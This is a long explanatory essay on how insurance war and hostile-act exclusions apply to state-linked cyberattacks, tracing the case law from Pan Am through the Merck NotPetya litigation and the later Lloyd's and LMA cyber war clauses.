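# Whether state-linked AI-enabled attacks can be insured under war and hostile-act exclusions

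## How war exclusions and cyber policies worked before 2017

A war exclusion is a clause under which an insurer does not pay for losses from war. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began to exclude war risks from marine policies in the eighteenth century, and practically every property policy now has some form of the clause. For most of that history the disputes were about ships, mobs and rebellions, but since 2017 they have been about cyberattacks. In June of that year, malware known as NotPetya spread to at least sixty-four countries, and the United States and Britain blamed Russia. The insurers of the American drug company Merck refused to pay, arguing that a state had caused the damage by a hostile act. They lost in a trial court and then in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023). Insurers have since drafted new exclusions for state-backed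 cyberattacks, and state hackers have begun to use AI systems for much of the work of an intrusion. Arguments over coverage still start from rules that judges set in cases that did not involve computers.

### Cover, exclusions and proof

An insurance policy grants cover and then lists exclusions, which are causes of loss that the insurer will not pay for. In *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled on a claim for an airliner that hijackers had blown up. The airline's policies covered "all physical loss of or damage to the aircraft", but a later clause excluded causes such as seizure by a government, war, insurrection and riots.

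This structure determines who has to prove what. Pan American only had to show that it held a policy and had lost a plane, which nobody disputed. The insurers then had to prove that the cause of the loss fell under an exclusion. If the evidence leaves the cause in doubt, the insurer pays. This matters a great deal when the dispute is over whether a government was behind an attack.

Courts also read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. Under New York's strict version, an insurer must show that the only reasonable reading places the loss outside the cover. The usual justification is that the insurer drafts the policy and the customer must accept its wording or go without. Pan American was a large company, but it faced what were in effect all the underwriters in the world who wrote this cover for American airlines. Judge Hays, who wrote the opinion,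 added that experienced insurers should expect narrow readings and set their premiums accordingly.

Courts generally read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer and require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, but both rules have limits. In *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to read a war exclusion against either side. It did not read the exclusion against the insurer because the policyholder was a sophisticated buyer whose own broker had supplied the wording. An insurer can also try to shift the burden of proof to the policyholder through a clause in the policy. In *Holiday Inns, Inc. v. Aetna Ins. Co.* (1983), Judge Haight of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that an insurer in an English case had used such a clause.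 The policy before him contained similar language, but he held that in the circumstances it did not relieve the insurer of its burden. A big company that negotiates its cover through a specialist broker may therefore get less help from these rules than a shopkeeper would.

### Property policies and cyber policies

An all-risks property policy insures buildings, machinery and stock against damage from any cause that the policy does not exclude. The list of exclusions can be long (the policies Merck held in 2017 had twenty), but this structure favours the customer because it covers unforeseen causes unless an exclusion applies. A standalone cyber policy, sold specifically for losses from cyber incidents, covers named events such as an intrusion or a malware infection. It typically pays for investigating the breach, restoring data and replacing lost income, and often for claims by people whose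 data leaked.

Property and cyber policies overlap. Merck's property policies counted the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data" as physical damage, and they also covered business interruption after a malicious act against its computers. Such express cover is called affirmative cover. Other property policies did not mention computers, but a court might well find that an all-risks policy with no cyber exclusion covered a cyber loss, even if the insurer had not intended it to. Insurers call this silent cyber. As the law firm Simmons & Simmons explained in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a company may then hold two policies that cover the same attack, and its insurers may dispute which of them pays.

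Standalone cyber policies kept the old war wording. According to Simmons & Simmons, in 2026 many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still carried a war exclusion identical or close to one the London market had used since before the Second World War.

### Why insurers leave war out

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops against fire, and each shop has a 1 per cent chance in any year of a fire that costs $100,000. The insurer can expect about 100 fires a year and $10 million of claims. It charges each shop $1,200 and collects $12 million, which leaves $2 million for expenses and profit. The number of fires varies little from year to year. Even 130 fires, an extraordinarily bad year, would cost $13 million.

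Now suppose the insurer covers the same shops against an event that strikes all of them together, with the same 1 per cent chance in any year and the same $100,000 loss per shop. The expected loss is still $1,000 a shop each year, but the insurer pays nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and owes $1 billion in the other. At $12 million a year, it would need more than eighty years of premiums to save that sum, and there is nearly a one in ten chance that the event happens within the first ten. Insuring more shops makes the fire business steadier, but it makes this business riskier because all the shops claim at once.

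War is the classic example of accumulation, the build-up of losses across many policies from one event. Lloyd's and the British Insurers Association made a War Risks Exclusion Agreement in 1937. That agreement had long lapsed by 2011, but Lloyd's was still worried about accumulation. In a market bulletin that year, *The underwriting of war, civil war and related perils*, it warned that the combined losses from war could threaten the financial position of the whole market, and it forbade syndicates, the groups that underwrite at Lloyd's, to cover war without prior approval. It also told them not to grant war cover by simply leaving out the exclusion, since a court might find the cover wider than they intended.

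Besides accumulation, insurers face the difficulty of pricing war risks. The New Jersey Appellate Division quoted an explanation from one of its earlier decisions, about the herbicide Agent Orange, that premiums are based on civilian experience of accidents and deaths, and that nobody has a good actuarial guide to the hazards of war.

Insurers buy reinsurance to pass on part of their own risk. A reinsurer takes slices of risk from insurers in many places, so a bad year for one of them is an ordinary year for the rest. But if one event hits the customers of all those insurers, the reinsurer receives all the claims at once. Reinsurers therefore exclude war, as insurers do. Slides from the law firm CMS reproduce a reinsurance clause that excludes losses "directly or indirectly arising out of" war, hostilities or warlike operations, whatever else contributed to them. An insurer whose own exclusion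 is narrower than its reinsurer's must cover the difference itself. Losses from malware can accumulate much as losses from war do, because companies that run the same software share its weaknesses wherever they are.

Policyholders could still insure against war, but they had to buy that cover separately. Between January and September 1970, Pan American paid about $4.6 million for all-risks cover on its fleet of Boeing 747s. It paid the London war-risk market another $190,511 for up to about $14.2 million of cover against the causes that the all-risks policies excluded. London was the only private seller and would not provide more, so the airline bought the next $9.8 million of war cover from the United States government for $45,000.

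### The two old wordings

The London clause is NMA464, named after the Non-Marine Association of Lloyd's underwriters. It excludes loss that comes "directly or indirectly" from war, invasion, the acts of a foreign enemy, or hostilities, whether or not war has been declared. It also excludes loss from "military or usurped power" and from conflict inside a country, from insurrection up to civil war. The last exclusion is for property confiscated or destroyed by government order. Insurers adapt the clause freely. The Indonesian insurer BCA Insurance's *War and Civil War Exclusion Clause* is numbered NMA464 but adds warlike operations, mutiny and civil commotion, so a policy that cites the number may not use the standard wording.

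American property insurers used different wording, which experts in the Merck litigation traced to the 1950s. It excludes loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or sovereign power, by military, naval or air forces, or by an agent of any of these. It applies whether the government rules in law (*de jure*) or in practice (*de facto*).

NMA464 mostly lists conditions that a country can be in, while the American clause describes an act and who commits it, and expressly applies in peacetime. On a plain reading, the American clause was the better fit for sabotage by a foreign government's agents outside a war, and the insurers who invoked it against Merck argued along those lines.

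### What the courts made of them

Judges were reading war exclusions narrowly by the 1760s. In 1766 a mob angry at the price of food burned a malting house in Norwich, and the insurer relied on an exclusion for "any military or usurped power whatsoever". In 1767 the court held that the phrase did not cover a riot. One judge said it meant a foreign invasion, or an armed rebellion that had taken over the power to make and enforce laws.

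Modern American law on war exclusions begins with a hijacking. On 6 September 1970, two men acting for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) seized a Pan American 747 over London. They forced the crew to fly to Beirut, where accomplices brought explosives aboard, and then to Cairo, where the aircraft blew up after the passengers got out. The all-risks insurers invoked nearly every word in their exclusions, but the Second Circuit upheld judgment against them. It held that "war" in an insurance policy means hostilities between governments, at least *de facto* ones, and that the PFLP was a political group, not a government. It also approved the trial judge's view that "warlike operations" do not include a political group's violence against civilians of an uninvolved country, far from any fighting.

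Two other parts of the opinion matter for later disputes. The policies excluded loss "due to or resulting from" war, and the court read those words as referring to the cause nearest to the loss. That cause was two armed men, not the conflict in the Middle East. The court observed that insurers can write their clauses to include more remote causes. It also held the insurers' knowledge against them. London underwriters had drafted an explicit hijacking exclusion in 1969, and in May 1970 a committee of one of the American insurance groups had conceded that the current war exclusions did not seem to work against hijackings, but the insurers kept the old wording.

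The insurer in the Holiday Inns case had used broader causal wording, which excluded loss that arose "directly or indirectly, proximately or remotely" from war, civil war or insurrection. Between October 1975 and the following spring, militias fighting over the hotel district of Beirut wrecked the Holiday Inn, and Aetna Insurance (not the Aetna of the hijacking case) refused to pay. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that Aetna had not proved war, civil war or insurrection. The militias were not governments and had not set out to overthrow the Lebanese government, and Syria was a state but was not at war with another. The broad causal wording did not help Aetna, because it applied only if one of the excluded events had occurred.

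Judge Haight knew that journalists and politicians all called the fighting a civil war, but he said his task was to give the words their insurance meaning. He also set a heavy burden of proof. If the evidence supported several reasonable views of what the fighters wanted, the insurer had not proved its own.

The Ninth Circuit decided Universal Cable two years after NotPetya, but the case concerned events of 2014 and the court applied these older principles. Universal had moved the filming of a television series, *Dig*, out of Israel when Hamas began firing rockets from Gaza. Its insurer, Atlantic, denied the claim in two days, after running some Google searches and reading one case, Holiday Inns. The trial judge sided with Atlantic, reasoning that any layperson would call the conflict a war. The appeals court reversed, holding that in insurance both "war" and "warlike action by a military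 force" have a special meaning that requires hostilities between *de jure* or *de facto* sovereigns, and that Hamas was neither. It left the separate exclusion for insurrection to the trial court. Lawyers writing in the ABTL Report (2022), a journal for business trial lawyers, questioned the court's choice of a technical meaning over the ordinary one and warned of sweeping consequences for California law.

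Judges have differed on how much a government's own view should count. In a London case about the same fighting in Lebanon, Mr Justice Mustill refused to ask the Foreign Secretary whether there was a civil war, because the minister would be answering a question of international law, while the court had to interpret a contract. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to the fact that the US government had never recognised Hamas as a sovereign and had listed it as a terrorist organisation. Both judgments concern the status of the fighters, and neither court had to decide whether a government's accusation proves who carried out an attack.

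Insurers won some of these cases. New York courts applied a war exclusion to a passenger's death on the *Lusitania*, which a German submarine sank in 1915. An English court held in 1918 that a bomb in the hold of the steamer *Tennyson*, which had sailed from Brazil, was an act of "hostilities". The court took considerable trouble to establish that the man who planted it was a German agent. American courts also applied exclusions to a warehouse fire in South Vietnam started by a drifting military flare, and to cargo destroyed by mortar shells in Haifa in 1948. The court in the flare case said in passing that a hostile act need not involve a weapon, and that putting out a navigation light could qualify if the purpose were hostile. More recently, in a dispute over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 above Ukraine in 2014, a court ruled for the insurer on "insurrection" and found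 no need to decide on "war" or "warlike action", according to Kennedys' *New York federal court finds war exclusion precludes coverage for lawsuit*.

In the three leading cases that insurers lost, the attackers were not a government, and in those they won, armed fighting was already under way. A destructive peacetime cyberattack by a state involves a government but no armed fighting, and by June 2017 no court had ruled on one. The New Jersey Appellate Division found no precedent on the exact "hostile or warlike action" wording, and no cyberattack case under any war exclusion. Insurers could cite the words "in time of peace or war" and the navigation light case, while policyholders could cite two and a half centuries of rulings in which judges had looked for something like an army.

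## NotPetya and the Merck and Mondelez lawsuits, 2017 to 2024

NotPetya reached Merck through M.E.Doc, a program that companies doing business in Ukraine use to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. Before 14 April 2017, intruders broke into the systems of M.E.Doc's developer and gained access to the source code and the update system. They put a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the updates, which customers then installed as usual. Merck's copy ran on a server in Ukraine that checked for updates automatically. Merck's internal investigation, quoted in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), found that the intruders had disguised their traffic as those routine checks.

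The malware began to spread on 27 June. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and over 40,000 in total. Merck said the attack knocked factories and essential programs offline and disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales.

NotPetya encrypted the data on each machine, left the machine unusable and displayed a demand for payment in Bitcoin. Some victims paid, but this could not have helped them. According to a statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Wired-GOV's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), the attackers had not built the malware to allow decryption. The ransom note also gave victims no identifying code, so the attackers would not have known whose data to unlock. The NCSC therefore called the attack destructive and not really ransomware.

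NotPetya moved mainly through trusted networks, not across the open internet. It used EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two tools for exploiting flaws in Microsoft's software that the company had already patched. It could spread beyond Ukraine through multinationals whose Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of the company.

Nobody has an exact total for the damage. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) put the number of infected computers at about 200,000 and the recovery costs of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, at roughly $300 million. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The attack also hit Russian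 companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

American prosecutors later said that three victims alone had lost nearly $1 billion. The three were a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug manufacturer that the prosecutors did not name. If that manufacturer was Merck, the prosecutors' total for all three is smaller than the $1.4 billion that Merck alone claimed. The two sums probably measure different things, and neither is a court's finding.

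### Which governments blamed Russia, and on what evidence

Ukraine accused the Russian security services within days of the attack, but Western governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia. On 15 February 2018 a British minister, Lord Ahmad, said that the Russian military was responsible, and the White House said the same a few hours later. Australia also blamed Russia, and S&P Global counted seven countries in all that did so.

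The British government gave the most reasons for blaming Russia. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* said that the primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that the attack "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise". The NCSC added that it had seen signs of a high level of planning, research and technical skill, and judged the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible. These reasons suggest that skilled people wanted to disrupt Ukraine and did not care about the ransom, but they do not connect the malware to any particular Russian unit. Any evidence that did so in 2018 stayed secret.

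The White House published a statement of a few sentences, without evidence. It called NotPetya part of a continuing Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine and said the attack showed Russia's involvement in "the ongoing conflict" there. The insurers' supporters later relied heavily on those words. A spokesman for President Putin, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), denied the allegations and called them part of a "Russophobic campaign".

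In October 2020, a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, four of them had developed components of NotPetya. The accusation was far more specific than the statements of 2018, but the department noted that charges are only accusations and that the defendants are presumed innocent.

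An insurer that has to prove who caused a loss can quote a government's conclusion to a judge, but it cannot produce the intelligence behind that conclusion or question the people who gathered it. The indictment names people and acts, but it came more than three years after the attack, when Merck and its insurers had already been in court for over two years.

### Merck's policies and the insurers' refusal

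Merck had bought twenty-six all-risks property policies for the year from 1 June 2017, and NotPetya struck in the first month. The policies formed a three-layer programme that would pay up to $1.75 billion after Merck had borne the first $150 million. They expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage. Pastor and Strutt (2023) noted in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed for manufacturers, drug companies and restaurants, that the insurers accepted that the loss fell within the cover they had sold. The case therefore depended on whether the exclusion applied.

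Merck gave notice of its loss in July 2017. The insurers replied with a reservation of rights, a letter that let them investigate the claim without agreeing to pay it. They did not expressly raise the hostile or warlike action exclusion until March 2018, a month after Britain and the United States had blamed the Russian military for the attack. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused the claim on 20 August. They relied on their consultant, Kroll, which had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely organised the attack.

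The insurers invoked the old American clause on "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its forces or its agents. The clause specifically mentions action in hindering, combating or defending against an actual or expected attack. Merck disputed that the insurers could attribute the attack to a state. According to Potomac Law's summary, Merck argued that NotPetya was a form of ransomware, which the policies covered.

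Merck's lawyers said in Covington (2023) that the company had sued over thirty insurers. Many settled, and eight were left by the time of the appeal. Those eight had sold $699,475,000 of the cover, just under 40 per cent of the programme. That figure is their share of the policies' limits, though news reports often treated it as money owed to Merck. A loss of $1.4 billion, less the $150 million deductible, would not have used up the $1.75 billion programme, so the eight might have owed less than their limits even if they lost on every point.

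### The trial ruling

Judge Thomas Walsh of the New Jersey Superior Court ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021, and his decision became public in January 2022. He decided the exclusion question by partial summary judgment, without a trial, because he thought no disputed fact could change the answer.

Walsh gave the words "hostile or warlike action" their ordinary meaning and read them alongside the earlier cases. He wrote that no court had applied such a clause to "anything remotely close" to these facts. Both Merck and its insurers knew that cyberattacks, some from private sources and some from states, had become more common, yet the insurers had kept wording that had hardly changed in years. Walsh concluded that Merck had "every right" to expect the exclusion to apply only to "traditional forms of warfare".

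Part of this reasoning could also favor the insurers. If both parties knew that states carry out cyberattacks, Merck knew it when it bought policies that excluded a government's hostile acts in peacetime. Walsh held the clause's failure to mention computers against the insurers because they drafted it and could have added a few words. New Jersey's rules for reading exclusions support that approach, but the argument rests more on those rules than on what Merck actually expected.

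He did not decide who carried out the attack. On his reading it made no difference.

### The argument over "hostile"

When the insurers appealed, they conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya and relied mainly on the word "hostile". They argued that it should have its broadest dictionary sense, meaning adverse, antagonistic or unfriendly. Under that reading, the exclusion would cover any government act that showed ill will or a desire to harm. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the insurers' trade body, supported them.

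A three-judge panel of the Appellate Division heard the case on 8 February 2023 (Liberatore, 2023, *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*). James Rocap, representing one of the insurers, told the judges that Russia had launched NotPetya to cripple the Ukrainian government and its main businesses, and that Merck's loss was "collateral damage". Judge Heidi Currier asked whether anyone had ever used the exclusion for a cyberattack. Rocap said he didn't know of anyone who had, but he also didn't know of any earlier event like NotPetya.

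Laura Foggan, who spoke for the trade body, argued more generally that an insurer excluding a whole category of events cannot list every form the category may take. If courts refuse to apply such exclusions to new events, she said, insurers cannot rely on any of them. The argument has some merit, since a clause that excludes fire does not need to mention lithium batteries. But the comparison works only if everyone agrees on what the category is, which was the point in dispute.

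Mark Mosier, for Merck, also argued from the dictionary. He said it still defines war in terms of armed force and has a separate entry for "cyberwar", while the policies mention only war. His fallback was that even if some cyberattacks could be acts of war, planting malware in accounting software and interrupting a company's business was not one. Currier seemed receptive to the fallback. She asked how the attack could be a warlike action when over 80 per cent of Merck's losses had occurred in the United States.

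### What the appeal court decided

The panel ruled for Merck on 1 May 2023, in an opinion by Judge Currier. It reviewed the question afresh and began with the rules that an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies and that courts read exclusions narrowly.

The New Jersey Appellate Division held that the clause requires "the involvement of military action" and does not exclude every government act motivated by ill will. In support, Currier reviewed cases in which New Jersey courts had enforced exclusions against policyholders. One cemetery's policy excluded the improper handling of dead bodies, and the claim was over the illegal removal of tissue and organs. Another policy excluded loss from lifting loads above a machine's capacity, and the customer admitted that its crane was overloaded. In each case the facts fell plainly within the words of the exclusion, and no court had relied on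 the broadest dictionary definition. To exclude Merck's loss, she wrote, the court would have to stretch "hostile" to its outer limit.

The opinion does not address a problem with requiring "hostile" action to be military. It is hard to see what "hostile" would then add to "warlike", and the panel had itself cited the rule that courts should give effect to every part of a policy. The insurers' reading had a worse problem, because if ill will were enough, a government's punitive seizure of goods or spiteful refusal of a permit would count as hostile action.

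Currier then turned to the earlier cases, several of which insurers had won. The insurers relied on a New Jersey decision about Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. The court had applied a war exclusion to veterans' injuries although the clause did not mention herbicides, and the insurers argued that cyberattacks were likewise a new form of warfare. Currier answered that the injured people in that case were soldiers fighting a war, and that the chemical's only purpose was to help them wage it.

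She also discussed a 1953 case about a soldier killed by a mine in Korea. His family argued that Korea was not legally a war because Congress had not declared one. The court preferred a realistic meaning, "actual hostilities between the armed forces of two or more nations", and applied the exclusion. That decision helped Merck because it defined war in terms of armed forces. It also makes it harder to argue that international law should settle such disputes, because the court deliberately set legal technicalities aside.

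The last comparison was with two merchant ships that collided in a wartime convoy. They were sailing together only because of the war, but a federal appeals court held in 1922 that bad navigation had caused the loss, so war-risk insurance did not cover it. Currier reasoned that NotPetya was likewise "not sufficiently linked to a military action or objective". The analogy is loose, because the collision was an accident and NotPetya was built to destroy data.

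The panel concluded that courts had long understood such wording to mean actions "clearly connected to war or, at least, to a military action or objective". This ruling is narrower than the trial judge's because it does not confine the exclusion to traditional warfare. The court declined the insurers' request to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. In New Jersey, the exclusion could still apply to a cyberattack that supports an invasion or one that a navy uses to disable an enemy's port.

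### What the court did and did not say about Russia

The opinion contains no finding on who carried out the attack. According to a footnote, the parties disputed attribution and the trial judge did not need to decide it. Currier reported Kroll's conclusion as the insurers' reason for refusing to pay, without adopting or rejecting it.

The judge also did not formally assume that Russia was responsible. She held that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack of this kind, on a non-military software company with non-military customers, "regardless of whether" the attacker was a private actor or a government. The insurers would therefore have lost even if they had proved that the Russian government carried out the attack.

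Other passages, however, do depend on a view of the facts. Currier called NotPetya "a non-military cyberattack" and placed it "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Neither description is obviously right if a Russian military intelligence unit launched it against Ukraine during a conflict between the two countries. The insurers' best criticism of the ruling starts from the fact that the court was reviewing a summary judgment, so it had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to them.

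### The insurers' best case

Five former American defence and cyber officials put the criticism to the New Jersey Supreme Court in June 2023. They included a former deputy general counsel of U.S. Cyber Command and a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Their lawyers, Menapace and Kennedy (2023), asked the court in *Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law* to take the case and send it back for a proper finding of facts.

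They argued that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, when Russian forces occupied part of eastern Ukraine. In their view, the GRU, which is part of the Russian military, used M.E.Doc to reach the Ukrainian government, military and economy, since attacking the software's makers had little strategic value in itself. They concluded that the Appellate Division had mistaken the delivery route for the target. They also argued that no criminal motive explained the attack, because paying the ransom could not undo it.

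The officials argued that malware that leaves computers useless should be treated like a missile that destroys them. Nobody would doubt that the missile strike was hostile, and it would not matter that the computers belonged to a private company near the intended target. The officials also cited the flare case from Vietnam, in which a court applied an exclusion to an accidental fire at a milk-processing plant. Of the older cases, this is the closest to Merck's position, because the plant belonged to a civilian business and no one had aimed at it.

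In their brief, Menapace and Kennedy showed at length that the law of armed conflict governs cyber operations in wartime, citing the Pentagon's law of war manual and the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the subject by international experts. They concluded from this that such operations are "by extension" hostile or warlike acts. That step is less persuasive, because the law of armed conflict exists to restrain armies and protect civilians. An operation can be subject to it without being what an insurer and a drug company meant by "hostile or warlike action" in a property policy.

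Four law professors had already warned the Appellate Division against mixing insurance law with international law. They argued that "war" and "hostilities" are terms of art for armed force between rival states, and that the US government had been careful not to extend them to malicious online activity. One of them later wrote in *International Law and Insurance Litigation*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, that insurance law is the primary framework for these disputes, and worried that conclusions in coverage cases could affect other areas of law. That concern is justified because a court that calls a cyberattack "war" to decide an insurance claim may give governments an argument for responding with force.

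Pastor and Strutt replied for the policyholders that, before NotPetya, the industry already had standard exclusions for loss from computer viruses and malicious code. Some of Merck's insurers had used them, but the ones still in court had not. After NotPetya, insurers rewrote the war exclusion to mention cyber operations, which Pastor and Strutt called a "tacit admission" that the old wording did not cover them. The argument from the existing exclusions is strong, and it resembles the hijacking case, where the court held it against the insurers that they had seen the gap and kept the old clause. The argument from the rewritten exclusion is weaker, since a careful insurer might clarify a clause that it believed already worked.

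The trade body also argued that a buyer as sophisticated as Merck should not benefit from the rules that protect ordinary customers. Pastor and Strutt objected that the same standard clause would then mean one thing for a homeowner and another for a corporation. They added that the lower courts had not relied on the rule that ambiguous wording is read against its drafter, because they found the wording plain.

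On balance, the insurers had a good case for holding a trial on the facts, but they would have had a weaker case at that trial. Proof that the GRU launched NotPetya as part of a war would have answered much of the Appellate Division's reasoning. But the insurers would still have had to persuade a court that damage that spread to the United States through a company's own network was loss "caused by" hostile action, and the clause lacked the broad causal wording ("directly or indirectly") that other war exclusions contain.

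### Whether an English court would agree

The law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026 that an English court "might well reach a different conclusion". But English judges would also read the policy as a reasonable policyholder would, so their starting point would be much the same. The main difference the firm stressed is that the London market has since reviewed its wordings to take account of cyber risk. That would help an insurer with a modern clause but do little for one relying on the words in Merck's policies.

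English case law may help insurers somewhat more than the firm's note suggests. In the 1918 case of the steamer *Tennyson*, covert sabotage far from any battlefield counted as hostilities. But Britain and Germany were at war, and the court had established who the saboteur worked for. No English court has ruled on a NotPetya claim under a war exclusion, so the firm's view is still a prediction.

### Mondelez and the two settlements

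Mondelez, the American food company, sued Zurich American in an Illinois state court in 2018 after the insurer invoked war and terrorism exclusions to refuse a property insurance claim of over $100 million for NotPetya. The dispute raised the same basic question as Merck's, and after the New Jersey trial ruling some observers expected the Illinois court to rule the same way. Johnson, in *Russian Warfare*, a comment for the Minnesota Law Review, thought the New Jersey judge had ruled correctly because the case was about a contract.

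The Illinois court never ruled on the exclusion because Mondelez and Zurich settled in November 2022. Reports of the settlement did not give the amount; Mondelez had claimed $100 million. Zurich was also one of the eight insurers still contesting Merck's claim, and it kept litigating in New Jersey for another fourteen months.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed on 19 July 2023 to hear the Merck insurers' appeal and scheduled argument for 4 January 2024. According to Advisen, the court record was sealed in the weeks before the argument date. On 3 January, three of the insurers told the justices that the argument would not go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) noted that a ruling could have set a national precedent. Both sides had reason to avoid a ruling, because the insurers risked a final defeat that courts elsewhere would cite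 and Merck risked a new round of fact-finding about Russia more than six years after the attack.

The settlement was confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024), and the law firm McGuireWoods (2024) wrote at the end of February 2024 that the terms and amount were still undisclosed. The $1.4 billion in the headlines is the loss Merck alleged, and no court determined the actual amount. The public record does not show how much Merck recovered from these eight insurers or from those that settled earlier.

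On 23 January 2024 the Supreme Court of New Jersey dismissed the appeals with prejudice, so the insurers cannot revive them. In its one-sentence order, *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024), the court gave no view on the exclusion.

### What binds later courts

The Appellate Division's ruling binds trial judges in New Jersey because the court approved its opinion for publication and the state supreme court did not vacate it. Another Appellate Division panel could disagree, though panels usually follow one another, and the supreme court could still decide the question differently. Federal judges applying New Jersey law would normally follow the ruling unless they had good reason to think the supreme court would not.

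In New Jersey, an insurer whose policy excludes "hostile or warlike action" cannot refuse a claim just because a foreign government sent the malware out of ill will. It has to show a connection to military action or a military objective. The panel confined itself to the facts before it, so it is unsettled how close that connection must be. An insurer with strong evidence that an army launched an attack to support its operations could try to argue that its case is different.

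Courts in other states and countries may find the Merck opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Its reasoning also depends on the wording of Merck's policies, so an insurer whose clause names cyber operations, or excludes loss arising "directly or indirectly" from hostilities, can argue that the ruling does not apply.

The trial judge's broader statement that the exclusion covers only traditional warfare is not binding. The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and the Mondelez case produced no precedent on the exclusion. Neither lawsuit established in court that Russia was responsible for NotPetya, so an insurer that needed to prove it in another case would have to start again.

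## Lloyd's requires an exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks, 2019 to 2023

While the NotPetya lawsuits were in the courts, Lloyd's began to change the policies. Lloyd's is a market, not an insurance company. Investors called members put up capital and form syndicates, which accept risks and pay claims. A company called a managing agent runs each syndicate and employs its underwriters, and brokers bring in most customers. At the end of 2022 the market had 77 syndicates, 52 managing agents and 384 brokers, according to Lloyd's in *How the market works*.

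The Corporation of Lloyd's supervises the market but does not sell insurance. As Lloyd's explains in *Corporation governance*, it reviews each syndicate's business plan, agrees how much capital the syndicate needs and monitors whether the managing agent follows the plan. It also protects the Central Fund, a reserve that backs the whole market. Syndicates compete but share that reserve and a credit rating, so a syndicate that takes on a ruinous risk endangers the others. Two British regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority, supervise Lloyd's.

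The Corporation of Lloyd's gives syndicates formal instructions in market bulletins. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the underwriters, publishes model clauses that syndicates may adopt, amend or ignore. Lloyd's eventually ordered syndicates to use an exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks but never ordered them to use the LMA's clauses, which some news reports missed. Lloyd's wrote around 20 per cent of the world's cyber insurance in March 2023, as Jon Guy reported in *Insurance Times*, so its decisions affected buyers far outside London.

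### Ending silent cyber

In July 2017, a month after NotPetya, the PRA told insurers to manage silent cyber, which it called non-affirmative cyber risk. It surveyed them in May 2018. Sweeney (2019), the PRA's director of insurance supervision, reported the results in *Cyber underwriting risk*, a letter to chief executives. Insurers' estimates of their silent exposure on property, marine, aviation and transport policies ranged from zero to the full limits. Some of that range came from differences in what they insured, but Sweeney attributed much of it to how they saw the risk. Some insurers thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major natural catastrophe in the United States. Most expected their reinsurers to pay, but they could not always show why. Sweeney told insurers to have plans by mid-2019 for reducing their unintended exposure.

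In Market Bulletin Y5258, Lloyd's (2019) required every policy for damage to the customer's own property that began on or after 1 January 2020 to either affirm or exclude cover for cyber losses. Its definition of cyber risk included accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks. Where local law prevented a syndicate from changing a policy's wording, the managing agent had to count the policy as covering cyber losses when calculating exposure. Lloyd's extended the requirement to liability insurance and reinsurance in stages, ending in July 2021. In December 2022 Lloyd's told a US Treasury committee, in *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), that 97.2 per cent of policies in the market had a clause affirming or excluding cyber cover.

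The reform settled whether a policy covered cyber losses, but not whether that cover still applied when a state was responsible. Merck's insurers refused to pay even though its property policies expressly covered corrupted data. Lloyd's told the same committee that it knew of more than forty war clauses in use, and that the most common was NMA464, the London wording from 1938.

### The four model clauses of November 2021

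An LMA panel debated new wording for about three years. On 25 November 2021 it published four clauses for commercial cyber policies, titled *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* to *No. 4* (LMA5564 to LMA5567). All four override any conflicting terms elsewhere in the policy. They exclude loss that the listed events cause "directly or indirectly", and Merck's insurers did not have this broad causal wording.

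These clauses define war as the use of physical force by one state against another, or as part of a civil war, rebellion, revolution or insurrection, whether declared or not. The definition also keeps some older London wording on usurped power and on governments that confiscate or destroy property. A cyberattack without physical force is therefore not war, however much damage it does, so the clauses needed another term to exclude it.

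That term, "cyber operation", means the use of a computer by a state, or by someone acting on its behalf, to block access to, corrupt or destroy information on a system that belongs to another state or is located there. The definition has no minimum level of harm, so wiping one laptop would qualify. It does not mention copying, so it is unclear whether espionage alone counts. It does not cover a criminal gang working for its own profit, even if the gang's home government tolerates it.

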